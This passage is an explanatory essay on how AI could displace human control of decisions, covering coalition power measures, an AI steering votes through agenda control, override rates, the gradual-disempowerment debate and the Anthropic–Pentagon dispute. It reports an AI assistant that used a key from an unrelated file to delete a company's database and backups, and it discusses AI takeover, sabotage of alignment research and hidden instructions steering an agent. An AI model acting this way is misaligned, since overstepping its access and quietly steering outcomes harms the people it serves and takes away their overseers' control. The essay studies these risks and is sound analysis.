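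Voting records can also mislead, as Dahl found with his chameleon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) describes Zelig, a man with no opinions who adopts those of whoever sits closest to him. On a committee of three that decides by majority, Zelig and his neighbour always vote the same way, so Zelig is always on the winning side. He meets the formal definition of a dictator, although he only follows other people. If an AI member copied someone like this, that person would in effect have a second vote.

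### People out, AI in

Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways people can lose their part in collective decisions. The first is "human disenfranchisement", by which they mean that fewer people hold decision-making roles. Bales uses the term more broadly. For example, between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer system called MiDAS decide whether claimants had committed fraud, often with no human involved. A state review of more than 22,000 of these findings later found that 93% were wrong. MiDAS was far cruder than a modern language model, so an institution evidently doesn't need a capable AI to remove people from a decision.

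In the second, "AI enfranchisement", AI systems gain decision-making power of their own. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would be the minister responsible for public procurement. This title makes no difference in the model. If officials can award a contract against Diella's recommendation, Diella belongs to no minimal coalition and is only an adviser. If no contract can go ahead without Diella's agreement, it belongs to every minimal coalition.

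The two routes can affect the measures differently. If a committee of five humans shrinks to three and needs two votes, two people lose their say without any AI gaining one. A measure that counted only AI members would not show this loss.

In the end state, the size and membership of the last coalition matter more than the fact that there is only one, because a human institution can also have a single minimal coalition. A committee that requires unanimity has one, made up of all its members, and nobody would say that they had lost control.

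Small deciding groups are also an old problem in social choice theory. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that, with three or more options, a voting rule can meet a short list of reasonable conditions only if one voter is a dictator. The rule must always produce a consistent ranking, respect unanimous preferences, and compare any two options without regard to the others. Grossi proves this using decisive coalitions, which are groups that settle the outcome whenever their members agree. Under Arrow's conditions, the overlap of any two decisive coalitions is also decisive, and repeating the step eventually leaves one person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that slightly relaxing the consistency condition still leaves an oligarchy, whose members decide everything they agree on and can each block the rest.

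The mathematics identifies the end state but doesn't show that it would be permanent. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives practical reasons why it might be permanent. The AI systems would have to choose to give power back, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly. *When the Machine Decides* (2026), an opinion piece in The Washington Stand, calls permanence RAND's "most sobering finding". This overstates RAND's position, because Moon and Boudreaux attribute the idea of a point of no return to "several theories" and offer measures for detecting when it is getting close.

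### An AI that sets the agenda

Ordinary majority voting avoids the dictator in Arrow's theorem because it doesn't always produce a consistent ranking. That inconsistency gives power to whoever arranges the votes, which is the third route, agenda control.

Suppose three councillors must choose one flood defence.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor 1 | Wall | Pond | Drains |
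| Councillor 2 | Pond | Drains | Wall |
| Councillor 3 | Drains | Wall | Pond |

Two of the three councillors prefer the wall to the pond, two prefer the pond to the drains, and two prefer the drains to the wall. The group's preferences form a cycle, so no option beats both of the others. The council's AI has no vote, but it decides which two options the councillors compare first. They then compare the winner with the remaining option.

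| First vote | Second vote | Final choice |
|---|---|---|
| Pond beats drains | Wall beats pond | Wall |
| Drains beat wall | Pond beats drains | Pond |
| Wall beats pond | Drains beat wall | Drains |

The AI can get any result it wants by putting that option last. Yet its Banzhaf index is zero because only humans vote.

The councillors could respond by voting tactically. If the wall comes last, councillors 2 and 3 know that the pond would lose to it. They prefer the drains to the wall, so they vote for the drains in the first round, and the drains win. But if the AI expects them to vote tactically, it can still get the wall by putting the pond last. To do so, it needs to know what the councillors want and how they will vote, and an assistant that drafts their letters may know both.

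Circular preferences are fairly unusual in a group this small. If three people each ranked three options at random, a circle would occur about once in 18 times. Without one, the order of votes makes no difference as long as people vote sincerely. An AI can steer the outcome more dependably by leaving options out. Suppose a majority prefers the wall to both alternatives, and the pond to the drains. The AI can get the pond by never mentioning the wall. A rule that it must always present at least two options would stop it from getting the drains, but it could still leave out the wall.

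RAND calls agenda control the most subtle of the three routes because people don't know about the options they never see. The coalition measures can detect it only if someone counts the screening as part of the decision. Suppose a plan needs the AI to let it through and then two of the three councillors to approve it. The AI belongs to every minimal coalition. It can change the result in four of the eight possible combinations of the others' choices, while each councillor can do so in two of eight. This gives the AI 40% of the power and each councillor 20%, whereas counting only the council's votes would give the AI none.

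The Washington Stand extends agenda control to search engines and news feeds, which can narrow what parents, patients and voters read and consider. But treating a search engine as a voter with a veto would exaggerate its power, because a parent who distrusts one can try another or ask a neighbour. The council's AI is closer to having a veto if plans can reach a vote only through it.

### The official who signs

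In many government decisions, an official approves or rejects a proposal without a vote. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss always has the right to overrule a subordinate. But if only the subordinate has studied the matter, the boss will usually accept the proposal, as long as their interests are close enough for her to expect it to be better than doing nothing.

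In their model, the boss learns enough to choose for herself with probability $E$, and the subordinate does so with probability $e$. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability

$$(1-E)\,e.$$

Suppose an official approves housing grants that an AI proposes. Checking one properly takes an hour, and she receives 40 in an eight-hour day, so she can check eight of them and $E$ is 0.2. If the AI always has a proposal ready, $e$ is 1, and the AI has real authority over 80% of the grants, even though she signs every one. If the department sends her 400 a day, the AI's share rises to 98%, although her legal powers have not changed and the AI may be the same model.

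Aghion and Tirole did not regard this as a failure. Overload and urgency both increase a subordinate's real authority, but a boss may also increase it deliberately by intervening less, because people work harder to find good projects when they expect their choices to stand. That benefit seems weaker for an AI, which will produce a proposal whether or not anyone is likely to overrule it. The stronger argument for leaving real authority with an AI is that it saves time and may decide better. An official who lets it handle routine grants has more time for a family whose case fits none of the rules.

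### Why override rates are ambiguous

Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have for each decision, and whether the AI handles one task or many. Override rates are attractive because most approval software already records them, but a low rate can mean that the advice is good or that nobody is reading it. The rate is the product of two other numbers:

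$$\text{override rate} = \text{share of proposals checked} \times \text{share rejected when checked}.$$

Suppose one official checks all of an AI's proposals and rejects 2%, while another checks a random 20% and rejects 10% of those. Both have an override rate of 2%, but only the first has real authority over all her decisions. Out of every hundred proposals, the second lets through about eight that she would have rejected if she had checked them.

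From 2014, Polish job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks were allowed to change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, found that they did so in fewer than one case in 100. Their reasons for leaving it alone included lack of time and fear of trouble with their supervisors, so the low rate is little evidence of whether the scores were right. Poland abandoned the system in 2019, after its constitutional court ruled against the system's legal basis.

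The result was better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff on the child-abuse hotline see a computer-generated risk score when they decide whether to investigate a report. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's permission to depart from it. They had other information about each family and evidently used it. Neither system was a language model that could argue for its recommendation, so both cases may be a poor guide to how officials treat an AI that can.

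The important question is therefore whether people override the AI in the right cases. A department could find out by having a second official decide a random sample of approved proposals without seeing the AI's recommendations. The second official should find few mistakes among the approvals of the official who checks everything, but about eight in every 98 among those of the official who checks a fifth. This method requires clear grounds for rejection. Where several answers are defensible, as in the farming cooperative trial, the department would have to vary which way the AI leans instead.

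### Time, scope and a way back

Time per decision helps interpret an override rate. The official with 400 grants a day has 72 seconds for each. That might be enough to confirm an address but not to judge whether a roof is unsafe. An average time per grant would hide this difference, so it makes more sense to compare easy and hard cases. An official who spends 72 seconds on every grant, however complicated, probably isn't checking the complicated ones. Long reading times prove less, since a person can read an AI's memo for an hour without looking at anything else.

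To measure agenda control, the department would need a list of the options the AI screened out. A reviewer could take 50 at random and judge how many deserved to reach the official. If five did, that would suggest that about 10% of the screened-out options were good ones, which nobody could tell from the shortlist. This check is harder when the AI generates the options itself, because there is no record of the options it didn't produce. A person or a different model could draw up a separate list, which would recover some of them.

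An AI's scope depends on what it can access as well as what it is assigned to do. According to The Washington Stand, an AI assistant at the software company PocketOS ran into a login error in April 2026, found a digital key in an unrelated file and deleted the company's database and backups in nine seconds. The company eventually recovered its data. Nobody had given the assistant authority over the database, but it was able to delete the data without human approval.

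Moon and Boudreaux also recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping people who know how to make the decisions. For example, a department could run for a week each year without its AI and record the backlog and the mistakes. This would be expensive, and some applicants would wait longer for their grants, but it is the only one of these indicators that directly tests whether people could take the work back.

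As of June 2026, RAND said it was developing "agency audits" that governments, companies and researchers could use to assess how each new model might affect human decision-making. Developers already test new models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks. The audits would need to examine the institution as well as the model, since the same AI has much more real authority over an official with 400 cases than over one with eight.

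A falling human share also isn't always a loss. Boudreaux feels that AI has increased his agency, because he can now write apps and build simulations that he couldn't before. A council that makes 60% of the decisions on 200 projects decides more than one that makes all the decisions on 50. The coalition measures describe how a group divides its power, so they would have to be read alongside how much the group can do.

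### How many humans are enough?

Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. The effect of such a rule would depend heavily on its details. For example, requiring one human in every decisive coalition would change nothing on the committee with three humans and two copies of an AI, because the copies have half the power even though they already need a human vote.

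If the requirement rose from three votes to four, no motion could pass without at least two humans. But the three humans could no longer pass anything alone, so the AI pair could block any motion. A better rule for this committee would be to require three votes, at least two of them human. The three humans could then pass a motion without the AI pair, and the pair would need two humans to pass one. The pair's share of the power would fall to a quarter, the same as each human's.

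Even an all-human committee may not be independent if its members consult the same AI. Suppose three people decide a motion by majority vote. Each would vote yes half the time on their own, and each has a 20% chance of following the AI's recommendation instead. When the AI recommends yes, each member votes yes 60% of the time, and the motion passes 65% of the time. When it recommends no, the motion passes 35% of the time. Changing the recommendation from no to yes therefore raises each member's chance of voting yes by 20 percentage points and the motion's chance of passing by 30, even though the AI has no seat on the committee and no control over the agenda. Requiring a minimum number of human votes would not reduce this effect, so an audit would also have to measure how the members' votes change with the AI's advice.

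## Could humanity lose influence without any AI seeking power?

A government could keep a human majority on every committee and still listen less to its citizens because it no longer needed their work or taxes. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argued that AI could weaken people's hold on the economy, culture and the state in this way even if no AI sought power. Companies, governments and individuals would each do what suited them at the time, and human influence would shrink as a result. Christiano's 2019 account of a slow loss of control put more weight on institutions pursuing what they can measure, and on AI systems that seek influence. Kulveit and colleagues presented a later version of their paper at ICML, a machine learning conference, under the title *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

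### Why institutions serve people at all

The argument starts from the claim that large institutions mostly give people what they want, although nothing guarantees this. For example, someone in a rich country can buy coffee almost anywhere. Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas are all paid to supply it, and the customer has money to buy it, usually from a job.

Kulveit and colleagues think institutions stay useful to people for two reasons. People control them deliberately, through means such as voting, boycotts, strikes and choosing what to buy. Institutions also can't run without human work and thought. An army needs soldiers who will obey, and a tax office needs clerks and people willing to pay. They consider this need for people more important than deliberate control, and harder to appreciate because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

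If AI does the work instead, both protections weaken. A strike achieves little if AI can keep the factory running. Institutions already reward some things that harm people, and AI may be better at earning those rewards. A company that profits from compulsive gambling, for example, could use AI to design games that are harder to stop playing.

The remaining claims are that power in one institution can be used to gain power in another, so people who lose economic influence may lose political influence too. If human influence declines in all of them, people could end up unable to command resources or affect events, and perhaps unable to feed themselves. Kulveit and colleagues call this an existential catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In Bales's terms, the process would begin as disenfranchisement and could end in incapacitation.

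In Kulveit and colleagues' argument, citizens lose power because institutions stop depending on them. This could happen even to someone who has never used a chatbot. AI advice poses a different danger, in which a person loses power by depending on an adviser, as Oberman's driver does.

### The economy, culture and the state

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the United States economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to workers for more than a century. Companies make what people want largely because people earn money and spend it. If AI can do nearly all work more cheaply than people, wages will shrink, and households will account for a smaller share of spending.

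Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder version of this in which people are richer than today, but a growing part of the economy serves purposes unrelated to them. In a more extreme version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

An ideology that ruins its followers usually loses them, which has limited how much harm any ideology can do. But if AI systems come to write, recommend and even read most cultural content, a harmful idea could keep spreading no matter how badly people fared.

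Kulveit and colleagues cite Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and those texts entered the training data of later models. Some models from other companies will now imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. This shows that an idea can spread partly because machines reproduce it easily, but Sydney spread mostly through people who found it funny or alarming.

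Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. Kulveit and colleagues cite historical work suggesting that this need gave rulers a reason to build schools and extend political rights. They compare a state funded by AI profits to a "rentier state", which is funded by a resource such as oil and has less need to consider what its citizens think. Soldiers and police can also refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and automated forces would remove that check on the government.

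### Fewer taxpayers, weaker protests

Suppose a government raises $120 billion a year, $90 billion of it from taxes on workers' wages and purchases. Over fifteen years, AI takes over most of their work. Total revenue stays the same, but workers now provide only $12 billion of it. The government proposes to cut school spending, and the unions call a month-long strike.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
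| Yearly tax from workers | $90 billion | $12 billion |
| Yearly tax from other sources | $30 billion | $108 billion |
| Workers' tax lost if half of them strike | $3.75 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Workers' tax lost if a quarter of them strike | $1.9 billion | $0.25 billion |

By this time, most people get their news from AI summaries. Saving the schools would require higher taxes on the companies that supply those summaries. The summaries mention the strike briefly and present the cuts as a sensible response to falling demand for graduates, so only a quarter of workers join, when half would have otherwise. The strike costs the government a fifteenth of what it would have cost before AI. The cuts go ahead, the next generation is less educated, and employers have even less reason to hire it. By the next dispute, workers pay less tax and have less to bargain with.

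The tax step has a precedent in oil states, but it is not inevitable. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, although it is only a partial test because it still needs its workers. The media step has less support, since chatbots had only modest effects in the election experiments and most of those effects faded.

A vote also counts the same whether or not the voter pays any tax. If the school cuts were unpopular enough, the government could lose the next election. For people to lose their influence in this way, AI would have to weaken elections as well as strikes. Kulveit and colleagues suggest this might happen if politicians ask AI which laws to pass and how to write them, so that elections continue but change less of what the government does.

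### Can anyone refuse to delegate?

Much of the argument rests on competition. A company that insists on human approval for every purchase will be slower than one that doesn't, and may lose its customers. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, that investors would ask why they were funding human-run firms that would earn them less. Countries face similar pressure in defence. A country that limits AI to protect its citizens' influence may fall behind one that doesn't, and will be more tempted to get round the limits if they put it at a greater disadvantage.

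In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Tom Davidson doubts that this pressure is strong enough to disempower everyone. Davidson points out that only a few countries and companies lead in AI. Their leaders deal with each other repeatedly, so anyone who breaks an agreement can expect the others to retaliate. Governments can also regulate companies. Davidson finds it hard to see why the people in charge would compete so fiercely that they lost their own power.

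One of the paper's authors replied that leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as being rich and powerful for a hundred years before an AI takes over their domain. Once some leaders accept, others have to do the same to keep up. The parties may also never agree on how to divide the gains from cooperation. Davidson, who tried to build the best case for the opposing view, added that to trust another country's AI, a government might need its own AI to inspect that system's training data and code. The other country would probably refuse, for fear that the inspector would pass on its secrets.

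The competition claim is convincing for routine work in ordinary markets but much less so for a handful of governments. It also applies to some decisions more than others. As Davidson notes, an owner can let AI run a business without oversight and still compete. The owner gains nothing in the market by also letting the AI decide how to use the profits.

### Owners, taxpayers and kings

If wages fell from 60% of national income to nothing, that 60% would go to the owners of land, shares and machines. Unless AI systems could own property, all those owners would be human, so humanity's share of income would still be 100%. Davidson therefore argues that the economic part of the paper shows how a small group of people could become extremely powerful, but not how humanity as a whole would lose out. AI could invest people's money for them. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax those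 wages at more than 50% and give the proceeds to people.

Jan Kulveit replied that investing well is hard during an economic upheaval, and that property and taxation both depend on state enforcement. People who live on investments or state payments need the state to keep its promises more than people with wages do. Another author compared a worker, who can earn more if their savings are stolen, with a pensioner, who may starve if they lose their pension.

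The same author pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI or Anthropic, even with an AI to advise them. Another participant answered that the rules that kept these people out would exclude AI systems at least as firmly. The barrier therefore favors rich people over poorer ones without giving AI an advantage over people.

Kulveit and colleagues think one institution can't simply correct another. For example, if a government taxes AI to pay everyone an income, it solves the problem of lost wages but gains leverage over its citizens just as they lose their economic leverage over it. Pettit would call this domination if the government could stop the payments at will. Davidson suggests giving everyone a sum that they must invest and letting them spend only the interest. People would then depend less on the government because they wouldn't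 need a new payment each year, though a later government could still change the law.

Humans might also keep legal control but lose actual control. Kulveit pointed out that Britain's tax authority collects money in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how much it collects or how the government spends it. A commenter objected that British kings didn't lose their power gradually and unnoticed. Charles I was executed after fighting Parliament, and James II was deposed. The commenter thought this looked more like an open takeover in a few countries, followed by peaceful surrender in others.

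The commenter is mostly right about the kings, whose example shows that a title can outlast the power it once carried. But Parliament wanted that power and fought for it, so the history is poor evidence that rulers lose control when nobody is trying to take it.

Kulveit has a stronger reply to Davidson on culture. Davidson expects people with money to keep control of culture because they choose what to watch and read, and those who choose badly will lose status. Kulveit answered that culture forms people's preferences, so whoever produces most of it can influence what customers want. Anonymous social media accounts run by people with almost no money can affect what a billionaire believes. This is Lukes's form of power, but it need not favour AI. Another commenter thought that pro-human groups paying for just 1% of AI-made content could still make it about as engaging as the rest, and that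 it would win if people preferred it.

### Would honest AI advisers be enough?

People with aligned AI assistants could ask the assistants whether humans were losing control. Davidson expects that truthful and extremely capable advisers would warn leaders well before a disaster and help them agree on how to avoid it. On this view, handing decisions to AI can strengthen people's control, for example when a council uses it to choose better drainage schemes, and refusing to do so could be a serious mistake. Davidson guesses that extreme concentration of power and a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI are each about ten times as likely as all humans losing power despite solved alignment.

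Kulveit answered by asking whom the AI would be aligned *to*. If a government's AI serves the state as an institution, officials may end up merely signing what it produces. If it serves the president personally, the president gains the powers of a dictator. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't notice the first problem and adjust the AI's goals, and why an AI that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's official aims, such as protecting its people.

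Good advice also helps only if it reaches people who will act on it. One reply to Davidson noted that political leaders already appoint bad advisers and listen to them. Davidson concedes that companies might not offer blunt AI advisers if customers preferred flattering ones, and experiments on training with user feedback suggest this is a real risk. But an AI that gives correct answers where people can check them may also be truthful where they can't, and the companies' own staff would have good reasons to want the truth.

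Davidson also questions whether AI could stay slightly misaligned for long. If AI systems were honest enough to do useful research, millions of them could work on improving alignment. If they secretly sabotaged that research, the danger would be the familiar one of AI that seeks power. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario is most distinctive when AI systems fall between these two cases, and they may not stay there for long.

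Other writers think another problem would remain after alignment. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, divides the challenge into two phases. If people succeed in the first, they must still find a stable way to keep control among AI systems that are better than them at almost everything. One of Kulveit's co-authors argued that people might fail even with a technical solution, because competitors may choose not to use aligned systems if they perform much worse than misaligned ones.

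The adviser objection greatly weakens the claim that people would lose control without knowing it, but it does less to weaken the claim that people would know they were losing control and be unable to agree on a response.

### Would people notice and resist?

Gradual change gives people time to respond. Davidson argues that society will understand this problem much better once it begins, and could then address it more effectively with AI's help. An AI takeover or a coup might leave no such opportunity, so Davidson would work on those dangers first.

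In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects more broadly that the feedback in Kulveit and colleagues' account always makes matters worse, as in the school example, where each defeat leads to another. Real societies also contain feedback that slows or reverses a change, as when people form movements, strike, pass laws or start conflicts. Jedlička finds little of this in the scenario.

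Jedlička adds that people respond to what they *think* is happening. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Similarly, a widespread belief that AI is about to make workers powerless could start a revolt while workers still have plenty of power. The revolt might not end well, but it would make a smooth decline much less likely.

Kulveit and colleagues answer that the process could also damage people's means of resistance. Past tyrannies depended on people to farm, work and fight, so a regime that failed them badly enough eventually collapsed. A state with automated police and an automated economy would not depend on people in this way, which is why they call the final loss of influence "effectively irreversible". But this answer applies only late in the process, because people can still force a change until AI can replace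 both workers and police.

Resistance could fail earlier if everyone left it to someone else. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, written soon after the paper, Kulveit complained about how people respond to the argument. A supportive commenter described the pattern as specialists in one system assuming that a system they know less about will solve the problem. An economist might expect the government to redistribute income, for example, while a political scientist expects economic growth to keep voters content. But relying on another institution isn't necessarily a mistake, because governments correct markets quite often. The critic of the school cuts, for instance, would have to show that the government, the courts and the voters all fail.

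### What earlier machines did

Earlier technology put many people out of work and still raised living standards enormously. Kulveit and colleagues accept this, but say that earlier machines took over narrow tasks. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to know which sum to do. If AI can do that too, displaced workers may have no better job to move into.

Good wages in the meantime wouldn't rule out a later collapse. In one simplified model in the paper, wages rise while AI automates some tasks, because the remaining tasks become more valuable, and then collapse before AI can do everything. The history of automation is good evidence about machines that leave people useful work, but weaker evidence about machines that don't, and nobody knows how completely AI will replace human work.

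Another commenter on Kulveit's post observed that modern economies also support many people who don't work. Rich countries spend a lot on the old and the severely disabled, which would be hard to explain if usefulness were all that protected anyone. Others replied that those who work love their parents and children, and expect to grow old themselves. This seems right, and it means that institutions can serve people out of affection and principle as well as need. But this support might not continue if nearly everyone were economically useless, because a small group of owners would then be paying for it.

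### From one person's reliance to a society's loss

Heavy use of AI by individuals doesn't necessarily cause a loss for society. If a town has ten engineers and one forgets how to judge a drainage scheme without AI, the other nine can still do it. The town loses that ability only if all ten have forgotten.

Suppose each of the town's ten engineers has an 80% chance of losing the skill within a decade. If their chances are independent, the chance that all ten lose it is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. But the engineers use the same software and work to the same deadlines. If this means they either all keep the skill or all lose it, the chance rises to 80%. Each engineer's risk is the same in both cases, so a study of individuals could miss the difference.

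People can keep the power to reject a decision but find it hard to judge whether they should, as when a town without engineers votes on an engineering scheme. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that long use of AI wears down the skills people need to oversee it. Repeated requests to approve an agent's actions may also make people pay less attention to each one. The three researchers draw on studies of older kinds of automation, and recommend designing agents to support the overseer's judgment and keep skills in practice. Their position paper gives reasons to expect the problem but doesn't measure how common it is.

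Skills can also disappear before anyone relies on AI for them. Students may not train as translators if they expect AI to take the work, and companies may not train beginners they plan to replace. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". It makes the expected change more likely, because companies that can't find skilled people have to use AI.

Researchers have observed parts of the path from individual reliance to social loss, but not the whole of it. Constantin (2026), in *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*, reports a study in which people accepted wrong answers from AI 80% of the time. That concerns individuals, as do the records of Claude conversations that Douglas and Duvenaud helped to analyse in *Who's in Charge?*

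Evidence from workplaces is more directly relevant to institutions. According to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026), a working group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied more than 20 companies and found that workers were supervising automated systems more and operating processes by hand less. Skill requirements did not change in a consistent direction. Supervising could give workers more control over the whole process or leave them approving things they no longer understand, so the finding is consistent with both sides of the argument.

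Reliance on AI could also benefit society as a whole. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests faithfully and keep pace with other AI systems. Davidson suggests that everyone could have an AI to defend their political interests. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer would depend heavily on such a delegate, but might have more influence over the housing authority than before.

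### The debate in 2026

CBS News brought the scenario to a wide audience on 19 October 2026 with *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*, in which one researcher called it "a civilization-scale problem". A day later, EconoTimes stressed that the 2025 paper describes a possible future, gives no probability or timetable, and offers no evidence that society has already lost control.

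In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Duvenaud put the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70 to 80%, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values. This figure is his personal judgment, not the result of a model. It covers more than the paper's scenario, so it can't be read as the probability of gradual disempowerment.

Even sympathetic readers disagree about what "gradual" implies. One commenter worried that it suggests many decades, when rapid progress in AI could compress the change into a few years or even months. Speed would affect several of the arguments. Davidson hopes that people will see the change coming and protect their influence, which they would have time to do if it took fifty years. If it took only two, most voters might lose their jobs while parliament was still debating the tax on AI profits.

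Another commenter asked for detailed stories of how a particular state or economy might change, because the paper mostly gives small examples of single mechanisms. Davidson made the same request, asking which harmful activities competition would reward and how strongly. A worked example like the school strike can show that the steps fit together, but its numbers are invented. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output and of major corporate decisions, which would begin to replace invented numbers with real ones. They also admit that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process, and that limits on AI would probably only delay it.

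## Who gains power when many people depend on the same AI?

The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued that one party's power over another equals the other's dependence on it:

$$P_{AB} = D_{BA},$$

where $P_{AB}$ is A's power over B and $D_{BA}$ is B's dependence on A. B's dependence rises with how much B wants something that A controls, and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere. A home builder depends heavily on a bank if he badly wants the house and no one else will lend him the money. Emerson also counted the cost of the alternatives, so a second bank that charges twice the interest helps the builder only a little.

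Suppose a finance ministry drafts its budget with one supplier's AI model. It must publish a budget every year, so the drafts are important to it. The ministry depends little on that supplier if it has kept its old drafting team and has a second supplier on contract, but it depends heavily on the first if the team has retired and a new supplier would need nine months to connect its model to the ministry's records, especially in the month before the budget is due.

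Emerson defined power as the amount of resistance one party could overcome in the other, and he did not limit it to the matter that created the dependence. The supplier could use the budget contract to get a higher price or help with something unrelated, such as planning permission for a data centre.

Emerson's definition is little help in analyzing a ministry that follows a slanted recommendation without noticing the slant, because the ministry offers no resistance. The definition is more useful once an official notices. The ministry will then complain and stop using the AI if it can, but otherwise it may have to accept the slant.

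### Why a shared supplier is stronger

Suppliers depend on their customers too. Suppose the ministry pays $20 million a year and the supplier has 500 customers who each pay that much. If the contract ends, the supplier loses 0.2% of its revenue and the ministry can't publish its budget on time. Emerson called this difference in dependence a power advantage. It grows as more customers join, because the supplier depends less on each customer, while each customer still needs the model as much as before.

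Emerson listed four ways the weaker party can restore the balance. The ministry can want the drafts less, perhaps by writing a simpler budget. It can find other sources. It can make itself more valuable to the supplier, for instance as a prestigious customer. Or it can join with others so that the supplier has nowhere else to sell. If 200 of the 500 customers threatened to leave together, the supplier would risk losing 40% of its revenue.

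He distinguished these from "cost reduction", in which the weaker party changes its own values until meeting the stronger party's demands no longer hurts. For example, a ministry might decide that regional spending tables, which the model handles badly, were never very useful. Its officials would feel better, but the supplier would have as much power over them as before.

### Four possible winners

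The ministry's dependence shows that it has become vulnerable, but not who can take advantage of that. The answer could be the AI system, its developer, a state or faction that directs the developer, or no one.

| Who gains | What has to be true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system | Its copies share aims that survive updates, and it finds new ways to pursue them when people resist | Its leanings disappear when the developer retrains it |
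| The developer | It can change the model's behaviour without customers noticing, or they can't leave when they do notice | Customers run their own copies or can switch quickly |
| A state or faction | It can command the developer by law, or has secretly made the model loyal to it | The developer can refuse and stay in business |
| No one | People can't do without the model, and nobody can steer it | Someone learns to predict and exploit its leanings |

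The first answer needs the most evidence. When Herdagdelen and colleagues gave their coding agent no side to take, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, so copies of a model can share leanings. An AI with an aim, rather than just a leaning, would look for another way when people resisted. The AI would also have to keep its aim when the developer trained the next version. At present a developer can retrain or withdraw a model, which in Emerson's terms gives the developer great power over the AI. That could change if the developer relied on the model to write its code and test its successors, because the developer would then be in the same position as the ministry.

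A developer does not need to retrain a model to gain power. In the trial with the farming cooperative, a few lines of hidden instructions were enough to determine whose side the agent took, and none of the 50 analysts suspected it. The developer also needs customers to stay after they find out, which is harder to achieve.

A state needs leverage over the developer, such as a law obliging companies to cooperate or contracts too valuable for the developer to risk losing. A faction might need only a few employees with access to the training process.

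One party can also lose power without another gaining it. Emerson noted that two parties who depend heavily on each other may both be "controlled by the relation itself". For example, a supplier might be unable to correct its model's habits because hundreds of customers have built procedures around them, while the customers are unable to leave. Kulveit and colleagues describe a whole society in roughly this condition. The condition may not last, though. If the supplier's sales staff discover that the model favours long contracts, for instance, and decide to leave the habit alone, the supplier has gained power.

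### The Pentagon and Claude

Two of these answers came before a court in a dispute between Anthropic and the United States Department of War (the Pentagon). Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Secretary of War Pete Hegseth demanded on 24 February 2026 that the company accept "all lawful uses" within three days. Anthropic refused. In early March Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days.

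On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Its opinion, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), relies on the fact that Anthropic builds restrictions into its model, Claude. Some are specific, such as a block on helping to make biological weapons. Others come from training Claude to follow a "constitution", a set of principles that Anthropic wrote. These restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once, and Anthropic and the government had recently disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation that was under way. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block functions the Pentagon considered necessary and allowed (quoted in Huamani, *Federal court says US government can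 label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

The judges disagreed about whether such a risk requires bad intent. The statute refers to people who may "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a product. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean only arranging or controlling skilfully, so it considered Anthropic's conduct regardless of motive. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read the law as aimed at deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She objected that under the majority's reading, any contractor willing to enforce its own terms becomes a threat. CCIA agrees with her.

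Henderson's distinction between known and hidden restrictions matters for judging a supplier's power, because a customer who knows about a restriction can plan around it or buy something else. But a contract doesn't list everything that a model trained on broad principles will refuse, and even a developer that hides nothing may not be able to tell a military customer exactly when its model will refuse a request. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

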